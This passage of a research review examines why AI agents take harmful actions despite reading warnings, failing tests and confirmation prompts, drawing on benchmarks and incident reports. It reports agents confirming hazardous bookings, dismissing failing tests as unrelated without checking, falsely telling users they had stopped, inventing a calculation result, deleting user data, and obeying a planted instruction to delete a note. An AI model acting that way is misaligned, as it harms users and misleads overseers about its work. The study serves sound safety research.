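wrong actions when all facts are right:  9.9 / (84.4 + 9.9) = 10.5%
wrong actions when a fact is wrong:      1.7 / (4.0 + 1.7)  = 30%
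```

The same calculation for Kev-9B gives 31% and 48%. The more accurate system therefore chose the wrong action much less often after reading correctly. Such errors make up a larger share of its total errors because misreading fell even more sharply. The results show that correct reading doesn't guarantee a correct action, but they don't show that misreading is harmless.

Some actions scored as errors weren't mistakes. In the simulated environments, the researchers could calculate whether an action scored as wrong was as good as the accepted ones. Of GPT-6.1's errors after correct reading, 34% were as good in ALFWorld, 64% in a grid world and 96% in a cooking game. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often asked the user or looked something up again when the accepted next step was to make a change the user had just confirmed, and the benchmark scores this caution as an error. The true share of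 GPT-6.1's errors that came after correct reading is therefore probably below 85%.

But the remaining errors don't look random. On 141 states, all 14 fast systems that got more than half of their actions right and could process most of the questions read every fact correctly, then chose an action marked wrong. Chance alone would produce essentially no such states. An answer key that omits a good action could also explain these failures, but GPT-6.1 chose an accepted action on 40% of the 141 states, so at least those have a right answer that a model can find.

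Most errors in ALFWorld and the cooking game make the agent take at most one extra step. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often agents take an action despite a warning that should have stopped them.

### Edits that models read but don't act on

Li and colleagues also ran a form of replacement test, in which they edited one field in a customer-service record so that the policy required a different tool call, then checked whether the model's choice changed. Jev, Clef (a 27-billion-parameter System One model), Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed the tool call in only 22% (Clef) to 57% (Qwen3.8-27B) of 83 comparisons. The best system, Eikos-27B, changed it in 72%.

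Clef did far better on a similar test in ALFWorld, where the edit moved an object to another place. It changed its action after more than 90% of these edits, so it doesn't generally ignore new information. The ALFWorld test may have been easier because an object's new location directly indicates the next command, while a changed field in a record matters only in combination with a rule.

The test counts only the model's top-ranked option, so these rates may understate how often an edit affected the model's preferences at all.

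### Trace length and distance

Gemma and Jev depend on earlier outputs. In ALFWorld states where the agent had to remember something it had seen, removing the history lowered Gemma's accuracy from 92.6% to 22.6% and Jev's from 87.2% to 13.7%.

The distance between the decisive output and the decision made little difference. When the researchers inserted up to 15 valid but irrelevant steps between the two, no system with reasonable accuracy lost more than three points. Fifteen steps is short compared with the histories in the long-context studies, so this result doesn't rule out an effect in longer runs.

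The length of the whole history mattered more, especially when the agent hadn't yet found the object it needed. Once the history exceeded seven steps, accuracy in these searches fell from 72% to 48% for Jev and from 91% to 55% for Clef, while Gemma's stayed between 72% and 82%. When the agent had already seen the object, Clef and Gemma stayed within about ten points of their short-history accuracy, even with histories of up to 23 steps. During a search, the model has to work out from many outputs which places the agent has already checked, but to return to a known object it needs only one output.

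### When the questions cover enough

A wrong action after correct answers may mean that the questions left out a fact the decision required. Li and colleagues give a condition for ruling this out. For a state s, let G(s) be the set of acceptable actions, and let S be all the states that share the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers to the factual questions. The questions are sufficient if

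⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

In words, at least one action must be acceptable in every state the agent could be in, given those answers.

Suppose an agent has to delete one of three backup folders, and a check has found that one of them holds the only copy of some records. A researcher asks the agent whether the check succeeded and whether it printed a warning. The correct answer to both questions is "yes", no matter which folder the warning is about.

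| Folder in the warning | Folders the agent may delete |
|---|---|
| March | April or May |
| April | March or May |
| May | March or April |

For any two of these states, there is a folder the agent may delete in both, but no folder is safe to delete in all three. Someone who knew only the two answers couldn't tell which folder to delete, so a wrong deletion after two correct answers doesn't show that the error was in the decision. If the agent also had to answer "Which folder holds the only copy?", its answers would contain enough information to choose a safe folder.

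A researcher can check whether the questions cover enough without running a model, but only if every state can be listed. This isn't possible in ordinary agent runs, so finding no counterexample there doesn't prove that the questions cover enough. Even when they do, the model's answers don't show that it used the facts it reported when it chose an action.

### Reading and combining at once

To meet the condition, Li and colleagues built 1,200 states in which the agent must follow a numbered list of rules. The list below is an invented example in the same form.

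```
1. fraud alert on the order        -> send to review
2. item arrived damaged            -> send a replacement
3. item came back within 30 days   -> refund
4. item still unopened             -> offer store credit
otherwise                          -> decline
```

The agent must apply the first rule whose condition holds. The history establishes four facts that the rules test and four that they don't, and later outputs sometimes reverse earlier ones. For example, if there is no fraud alert, the item arrived damaged and came back after 12 days, and the customer has moved house, the right action is to send a replacement. The four tested facts always determine one right action, so a model that correctly answers questions about all four but chooses the wrong action has failed to use facts it could report.

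The table shows how often six systems chose the right action when given the history alone, a list of all eight facts without the history, or the history plus their own earlier answers to the factual questions.

| System | History alone | List of facts alone | History and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
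| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Torchcast-27B | 93.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

Jev could read the facts from the history and apply the rules to a list of facts, but it lost about 20 points when it had to do both at once. SimpleJev-27B lost 45 points. Other models largely avoided this problem. When given only the history, Gemma chose correctly in 99.1% of states, and four System One models did so in 95 to 98%.

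The length of the input doesn't explain the loss. Adding the four relevant facts to the history raised Jev's accuracy to 97.4%, while adding the four irrelevant ones in the same format lowered it to 75.1%. Moving the decisive outputs to the end of the history raised accuracy by only about 8 points.

In 125 of its 251 errors, Jev skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied, for example by refunding the damaged item. In another 103, it acted on a fact the rules didn't cover, for example by updating the customer's address, and in the other 23 it took the default action even though a rule applied. Clef erred mainly by acting on irrelevant facts, and removing them raised its accuracy by 33 points to 92.4%.

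Because the rules are explicit, ordinary code can also select the action. The researchers asked each model for the facts and used a program to apply the rules to its answers. This produced the right action in 99.6% of states for Jev, 98.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, 100% for Clef and 96.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. This method works only where someone can write down the rules and the questions in advance, as with a refund policy or a list of folders that an agent must never delete.

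Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied unreliable tools, found a similar failure in small two-player games. In their paper, *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Jev received a table of payoffs and had to choose one of three actions against a rational opponent. In games where the action with the highest average payoff was wrong, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet when asked separately, it predicted the opponent's action correctly in 90% of cases.

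When code added Jev's own prediction of the opponent's action to the game description, Jev's accuracy rose to 94%. When that prediction was wrong, Jev still chose the best response to it in 24 of 26 calls. Without the written prediction, Jev chose no better in games where its separate prediction was right (32%) than where it was wrong (35%). This is a clear case of a model not using an answer it can give, although the answer here is an inference about the opponent rather than a fact Jev had been shown.

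Language models also have this difficulty outside agent tasks. *Composition Collapse* (2026) gave models facts about dates and periods and asked both simple questions and a question that combined them. When models answered every simple question correctly, they still got the combined question wrong 88.9% of the time. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found lower rates of this failure, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

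Reasoning also seems to remove most of the problem in the constructed states. GPT-6.1 had read all four tested facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors there. Most of its errors were therefore misreadings, which explains why its own answers didn't help.

### Missing sub-goals on real tasks

Adding a model's own answers helped much less on states from the original benchmark. For most of the fast systems, it raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points, while adding the correct answers raised it by 2.9 to 7.1 points.

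Listing the questions without answers added 0.6 to 3.0 points for most systems. Jev gained 1.8 points from the questions alone and 2.1 from the questions with its own answers. A question may direct the model to a fact that would otherwise have had little influence on its choice, so a model that answers correctly may give that fact less weight when nobody asks about it. But the gain was small, so drawing attention to these particular facts left most of the errors in place.

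The next sub-goal, or intermediate step, was often missing. Yang and colleagues describe an ALFWorld task in which the agent holds an unwashed butter knife and must "put a clean butterknife in drawer". Jev sent the agent straight to the drawer instead of the sink. It had correctly identified what the agent was holding, but the task doesn't state that washing comes next.

Li and colleagues tested what information would help Jev choose actions in 644 ALFWorld states. Without help, Jev chose correctly in 71.6% of them. Providing a list of facts chosen for the decision raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while stating the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3. In 41% of its original errors, Jev had answered every factual question correctly but named the wrong sub-goal. In another 37%, it had answered the questions and named the sub-goal correctly but still chose an action that didn't serve that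 sub-goal.

The sub-goal added only about 6 points for Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, and almost nothing for GPT-6.1, which already chose correctly in 95.3% of states. It gave the expected sub-goal in only 35.2% of states, so a model can evidently choose well without dividing a task the way the benchmark does.

Extra facts sometimes made the choice worse. In states where the agent had found one object it needed but not another, a list that included unvisited places led Gemma to search instead of fetching the object it had found. Gemma's accuracy on these states fell from 65.9% to 34.1%. A correct summary can therefore mislead a model if it makes one part of the situation more prominent than the rest.

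The wording of a task can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues asked Jev for the next step, it always named the right one if the instruction was "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", but did so only 33% of the time if the instruction was "put a clean butterknife in drawer". At steps where following the task's wording would be a mistake, Jev acted correctly in 68% of cases with the first, explicit instruction and 6% with the second.

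Yang and colleagues then had a program try every available command in a copy of the game and show Jev the results. Jev completed 116 of 134 games, up from 42. An agent working on a real server rarely has an exact copy to test a deletion on, though some commands offer a preview.

### Agents that write reasoning

Most of these results come from models that choose from a list without writing anything, whereas an ordinary agent has to produce the action itself and can reason first. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) also cautions that results from such models depend on the options supplied, and that savings at individual decisions don't always improve results on whole tasks. The benchmark's rates therefore can't be applied directly to coding agents.

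Reasoning helps most when the model writes it just before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi found that earlier reasoning kept in the context was a poor substitute for new reasoning. When a later event made the earlier reasoning wrong, an agent that wrote no new reasoning responded little to the event.

Even with new reasoning, a model can answer questions correctly and still choose a bad action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, in a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a direction, and separately asked it six questions about the current state.

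The preferred direction changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). In 161 cases the model switched from a best direction to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. The model's preference therefore usually changed for some reason other than a corrected fact. The factual answers come from only 46 decisions, so the percentages may not hold more widely. In three further examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

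Tests of hidden states support the same conclusion. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that models' internal representations of a game were more accurate than their verbal reports but only weakly connected to their actions.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) provides the best evidence from frontier models. Four models managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and had to explain each weekly order in writing. They had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from delivery times and similar signs. Their explanations named 84 to 88% of the problems, typically within a week.

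Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores all the signs and 1 matches a program that calculates each problem's probability from the same observations. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23. These last two models named problems slightly faster than the others but did worse than the rule that ignores the signs.

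In one run, Claude had no stock left and had diagnosed a congested port. It ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, but those units were stuck behind the congestion. In another, DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by placing so many orders and paying so many fees that the costs continued long after the canal reopened. Both models noticed the problem and changed their actions because of it, but they responded badly.

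The right order depends on both what the problem is and how long it will last. The comparison program had the exact probabilities for how long a problem would last, while the models had only a general description. Part of the models' shortfall may therefore be due to lacking this information rather than failing to act on what they had noticed. Each model also played each scenario only once.

Longer tasks add another source of failure because the agent has to find the facts itself. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six personal-assistant systems, and human reviewers checked the main problem in 1,936 failures. The most common problem was missing or unassembled information (30.2%), followed by failing to take or adjust an available action (21.3%). The first category covers both facts the assistant never obtained and facts it had but didn't put together, and the reported figures don't separate the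 two.

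## Warnings, failed tests and confirmation prompts that change nothing

Some tool outputs, such as warnings, failing tests and confirmation prompts, are meant to stop an agent or change its course. An agent that goes ahead anyway may not have known that it should do otherwise. Researchers have tested this most closely with agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

### Harmful bookings in SEAM

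In the SEAM benchmark, agents book, order or approve things on behalf of a third person. The basic version contains no warning, so the agent has to combine a fact about the person with one about the item, as with the pregnant client and the 40 °C hot tub. Zhou and colleagues wrote 150 such conflicts and built 600 tasks from them, each taking at least 10 to 12 steps and ending in a confirmation. The site's server log records what the agent confirmed, so no language model has to judge the outcome. Each task also has a harmless version, such as one with the water at 32 °C, which shows whether an agent stops because of the hazard or because it can't do the task.

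Two people reviewed a sample of the tasks without knowing which were harmful. In 144 judgments of harmful tasks, they never said that a careful assistant should carry out the request as it stood.

The table shows how often four models carried out the harmful action, first with reasoning off and then with high reasoning effort. In the second column, the agent has to work out the hazard itself. In the other two, one sentence states the hazard, either in the email that contains the request or in the user's instruction.

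| Model | No warning | Warning in the email | Warning in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% → 51.9% | 57.6% → 18.0% | 7.4% → 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 70.9% → 17.5% | 54.9% → 6.1% | 16.9% → 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% → 40.4% | not tested | 22.0% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% → 47.3% | 81.1% → 28.4% | 10.9% → 1.6% |

Reasoning reduced the harm in every case, but by very different amounts, even for the two DeepSeek models, which are builds of the same system. It lowered the rate without a warning by 26 points for one and 53 for the other.

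Agents that carried out the harm rarely told anyone about the risk. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 131 of the conflicts. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-Max did the harmful thing in 93.6% of runs, and the share of runs in which it did so without naming a risk to the requester or in its final message to the user was also 93.6%. With reasoning, the two shares were 51.4% and 50.1%. If any mention of the person's condition counts as telling someone about the risk, the share of runs that were both harmful and silent falls to 85.2% without reasoning and 40.2% with it.

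More reasoning can also keep an agent from finishing. At high effort, GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harm in 0.2% of runs but completed only 24.2% of the matching harmless tasks. When it failed to finish those, it had usually gone back and forth between the same pages until it ran out of steps. At low effort, it carried out the harm in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the harm. It stopped and named a risk in 90.3% of the harmful runs, but also in 16.0% of the harmless ones. An agent can therefore find the hazard from these pages, although some models do so partly by being too cautious.

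### Did the agents know?

The paper's title states that computer-use agents know the harm and commit it anyway. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave each model all the pages of a task at once and asked three separate questions: what the record showed about the person, whether anything should stop the confirmation, and whether to proceed or stop.

The models reported the recorded fact correctly in 84 to 95% of tasks, so by this measure they had read it. With reasoning, they answered "stop" for 90 to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15% of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, the figures were 62 to 73% and 38 to 44%, so they judged the hazard poorly even when they could see every page.

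The next table compares each model's answer with what it did on the same harmful task.

| Model | Answered "stop" | Did the harm after "stop" | Did the harm after "proceed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 62% | 68% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 94% | 48% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no reasoning | 73% | 62% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, reasoning | 97% | 16% | 75% |
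| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 90% | 40% | 84% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that with reasoning, the models had answered "stop" for 81 to 89% of the harms they caused. This share is not very informative by itself, because the models gave that answer for nearly all harmful tasks. A more informative result is that they caused harm much less often after answering "stop" than after answering "proceed", so their stated judgments had some connection with their actions. However, with reasoning, each model answered "proceed" for only 12 to 45 tasks, and these were probably the harder conflicts.

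In the test, the models could identify the hazard when someone placed the pages side by side and asked about it. During a run, an agent sees the pages one at a time and has to check for the hazard without being asked.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the review page, where the next click confirms the booking. They either let the agent continue or first asked it whether to carry out the action as it stood. The question lowered harmful confirmations from 75.9% to 64.4% with reasoning and from 91.8% to 86.4% without it.

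The effect depended on where the agent had seen the fact about the person. When the fact was in the booking site's on-screen record, the model with reasoning answered "stop" in 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell from 64% to 37%. When the agent had read it in the email several steps earlier, the model answered "stop" in only 9 to 14% of tasks, and asking made little difference. Zhou and colleagues draw a considerably weaker conclusion than the claim in their paper's title. They conclude that the main problem is the agent failing to carry the fact over from the earlier screen, rather than overriding a known hazard when it clicks.

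One possible explanation is that their harness drops older screenshots and the model's earlier reasoning. It also instructs the model to reply with only an action, so the agent has almost nowhere to note a hazard.

In one logged run, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 had to order a paraffin ointment for a man who smokes in bed, which is a fire hazard. At step 2 it noticed the hazard and wrote that the order should not go ahead and that it should tell the user. At step 5 it placed the order. By then the harness had deleted the earlier reasoning, and the email was probably no longer among the three screenshots in the context, so the record doesn't show that the agent still had the information about the hazard. The agent's final message claimed that it had "stopped short of confirming", although the server had already logged the order.

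The same problem affects the finding that this model stated the conflict in most of its harmful runs. The count includes anything it wrote before the decision, so the statement may have been gone by the time the model confirmed.

But lost text can't explain all the harm. Before building the full benchmark, Zhou and colleagues ran a four-step pilot with 30 other conflicts, using only tasks where the model could tell the harmful version from the harmless one when asked. The agents still carried out the harm in 65 to 94% of runs, and in 67 to 93% when both facts were on one screen. The harness had little opportunity to drop text in such short runs. In the replays, the model with reasoning answered "stop" on the review page 66 times but went on to confirm in 14 of those cases.

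Together, the results support the claim that these agents could have recognised most of the hazards, but only a minority of the replayed runs provide evidence that the agent knew of the hazard when it clicked.

### Warnings on the screen

When the warning sentence is in the email about the spa booking, the email states both the client's medical advice and the temperature of the tub, so the agent no longer has to combine information. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still made 57.6% of the harmful bookings, compared with 7.4% when the same sentence was in the user's instruction.

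To test whether the gap arose because the user has more authority than the email's writer, Zhou and colleagues added a version in which the user's instruction quotes the warning from the email. The warning's location mattered far more than its source. In a comparison limited to three of the versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning did the harm in 58.3% of runs when the warning was in the email, 14.4% when the user quoted it and 7.6% when the user stated it as their own.

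Whether the information is in the instruction or the email affects both its format and how long it stays in the context. An instruction is text and stays for the whole run, while the email reaches the model as a screenshot that the harness soon drops. The pilot separated these two effects better because its runs were so short. It presented the same conclusion either in a screenshot or as text labelled as a note from the page. Using text instead of a screenshot lowered the harm from 71% to 39% for DeepSeek without reasoning, from 25% to 7% with reasoning, and from 45% to 4% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A harness that copies on-screen warnings into text might therefore prevent some of the harm, though nobody tested this on the full tasks.

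A general reminder helped less. Zhou and colleagues added an instruction to check the current and earlier screens for anything that makes the next action unsafe. This lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's harm rate by about 22 points, to 28.3% with reasoning and 55.5% without, but also lowered its score on the harmless tasks by 3 to 5 points.

Sometimes an agent notices a warning only after acting. In one SEAM run, the agent had an email open at step 1 warning that a delivery would overload the van. It dispatched the van, then wrote that it had noticed an important warning and would mention it in its reply. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks where the agent had to cancel something and a second record also matched the request. In one condition, in 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with the cancellation, its final message then mentioned the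 other match. A final message that describes a problem is therefore poor evidence that the agent noticed it before acting.

Agents can also give warnings too much weight. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), false warnings in untrustworthy content caused agents to withhold legitimate actions, and prompts telling agents to put caution first could make this worse. The effect varied a lot between models and with the wording of the risk. An agent that stops for every warning would do well on SEAM's harmful tasks, but anyone able to add text to what it reads could stop it from working with a false warning.

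### Failing tests dismissed as unrelated

Coding agents run tests to check their changes, but some finish while a test is still failing. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features. Each feature began with one request, followed by one to nine more that extended it, and the agents built on their own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never received the results and had to rely on tests they ran themselves.

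Three language models labelled what happened in each run by majority vote. Three of the labels concern failures that an agent saw or could have found.

| Question | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent stop working? | After a successful check; without checking; dismissed a failure; ignored a failure; did no work |
| What supports a dismissal? | A test on the starting code; nothing; the run contradicts it |
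| Did the agent find its error from an earlier request? | Missed it; noticed it but left it; repaired it |

An agent *dismisses* a failure if it states that the failing test has nothing to do with its changes or was already failing. It can check this by running the same test on the code as it was before the request. In this invented example, the agent would be right about one test and wrong about the other:

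```
with the agent's changes:   2 failed   test_login, test_export
on the starting code:       1 failed   test_login
```

The agents ended with a failing test in 367 cases, about 14% of all requests. In 321 of these (87.5%), they called the failure unrelated or pre-existing, but in 298 of the 321 (93%) they had not first run the test on the starting code. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those 298 dismissals the run contradicted, or how many of the other 46 failures the agents ignored without comment.

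An agent that dismisses a failing test without checking may still be right. Agents passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour in 45.2% of cases when they ended with a failing test, and in 52.7% when they ended with a passing one. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same request, the gap was 5 points. A failing test was only a weak sign that the new code was wrong, partly because the agents' own tests were generally a poor guide. The hidden tests don't show whether a particular dismissal was right, because the new behaviour can work even if the agent's changes broke something else.

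An agent can also be right that a test was "already failing" and still be at fault. After the first request, the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work, so the failure may come from a mistake it made in the previous request. Of the later requests that failed, 72.9% failed at least partly because of an error from an earlier request.

An agent that explains why it is dismissing a failing test has noticed the failure. It may believe without evidence that the failure is unrelated, or it may be indifferent to it. Classifying the agent this way can't show whether it used the result, but replacing the failing result with a passing one could. If the agent finishes equally often in both cases, the failure affected what it wrote but not its decision to stop.

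When the previous request had failed the hidden tests, agents missed the error in 94.9% of cases. They usually had no failing output to disregard, because they never saw the hidden results. In 713 cases, the agent's own last test passed after such an error, but only 24.5% of these cases passed the hidden tests. Agents in these cases lacked evidence of the error because they rarely went back to test earlier behaviour. Agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 cases, repairing it in 34 of them and leaving it in the other 16.

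The labels seem reliable enough for these comparisons. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 41 of 44 judgments about the evidence for a dismissal and on 56 of 60 about earlier errors.

### What incident reports and system cards establish

The cause of a destructive incident in ordinary use is often harder to establish than the cause of a failure in a benchmark. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model tried to overwrite a variable that points to a directory and accidentally wiped the user's whole home directory, which is a different problem from disregarding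 a warning. This happened in "a handful" of cases in which the model had full access to the computer and ran without a sandbox, a protected environment that limits what it can change.

That account is the developer's summary, not a log. It describes a badly written command and mentions no warning, so although the incident is serious, it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 received a warning and continued. Showing that would require a log of what the tools returned just before the deletion and whether that output was in the model's context.

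*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* includes a trace of a less harmful failure. A user asked an agent to convert 1,250 US dollars to Indian rupees. The agent's instructions required it to use a separate calculation tool and to stop if a tool reported an error. The tool returned no number, only code or a message that it had finished processing the request, but the agent still gave the user a complete calculation with a final amount.

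The final amount can't have come from the calculation tool, so the agent didn't follow the output it had received, but the trace doesn't show whether the agent noticed that the number was missing. The rule about errors may not have applied, because it depended on a status field and the tool's message suggested success.

An agent's reasoning sometimes shows that it noticed a risk before acting. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent built on o4-mini that was setting a file permission. The agent reasoned that 777, which lets every user of the computer read, change and run a file, was insecure and that 700, which restricts access to the owner, was safer. It then set 777. This is consistent with the agent ignoring a risk it had noticed, but a single run can't show whether the concern made the action less likely. The agent's reasoning also suggests that it treated 777 as what the user wanted.

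System cards, in which developers report safety tests of their models, could provide evidence from newer models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes a test of whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The GPT-5.6 card has sections on accidental data destruction and on asking users for confirmation when the model operates a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments.

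These tests measure outcomes, so a lower rate of destructive actions could mean that the model makes better use of warnings, writes fewer faulty commands, or asks the user more often. To measure how often models disregard tool results, a test would need to count only runs in which an output gave a reason to stop, and compare them with runs in which the same output gave none. SEAM's harmless twins provide this comparison. The OpenAI findings above don't include one, so we can't infer from them how often these models disregard a tool's result.

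### Confirmation prompts

Yao, Yang and colleagues found in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) that many destructive tools don't ask for confirmation. An agent that didn't pause may therefore have had no prompt to ignore. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current agents run a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result.

Sometimes the reason to pause is in the user's request rather than in a tool's output. In one *AgentAbstain* case, the request went from archiving a single file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. The agent should have asked first, but the case doesn't show that it disregarded a tool.

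An agent can also stop asking for confirmation because of something it stored earlier. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent not to ask before deleting one unimportant file. The agent saved a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", which the user had never said. The researchers then tested a riskier request, to remove a step that restores access rules for stored data. Without the note, none of the agent's ten runs was unsafe, and in the published example it explained the risk and asked for confirmation. If an agent with such a note doesn't ask, someone who reads only the current task would be misled about why.

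Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test of a confirmation requirement. In a list of notes, they planted an instruction to delete a note that the user wanted to keep. One version of the deletion tool rejected any call without the argument `confirm=true`, which was named in both the tool's description and its rejection message. Four of the five low-cost models tried to carry out the planted instruction. When the instruction didn't mention the argument, these models supplied it themselves and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. Without the requirement, all 180 attempts succeeded.

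The requirement stopped about a quarter of the attempts, but its effect differed greatly between models. Qwen3.7-Flash completed 51 of its 52 attempts, and Mistral Small completed 17 of 35. These numbers don't measure how often the models disregarded a refusal, because a model could read about the argument in the tool's description and include it in its first call. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried to delete the note.

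The `confirm=true` argument was also a weak test of judgment, because it gave the model no new information about the note. A model that has already accepted the planted instruction may treat the argument as one more required field, like a date or a file name. Yao and colleagues don't count it as human confirmation, because the model can supply it without anyone else agreeing.

SEAM's review page is closer to the prompts people see online, because it shows the booking and requires one more click. Agents often clicked through it, but Zhou and colleagues had no version without the page, so we can't tell whether it prevented any bookings. In their replays, adding a question to the page had a modest effect overall and a larger one when the fact about the person was on the screen.

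No result here isolates the effect of the information in a confirmation prompt. A replacement test could do this by keeping the history before a deletion fixed and varying only the tool's reply. The tool could delete the folder at once, ask "Continue?", or ask "This folder holds the only copy of the March billing records. Continue?" If an agent answered yes 95 times out of 100 to both questions, it would be treating the prompt as a formality. If it answered yes 95 times to the first and 10 times to the second, the pause alone would be preventing 5 deletions in 100, and the stated fact would be preventing another 85.
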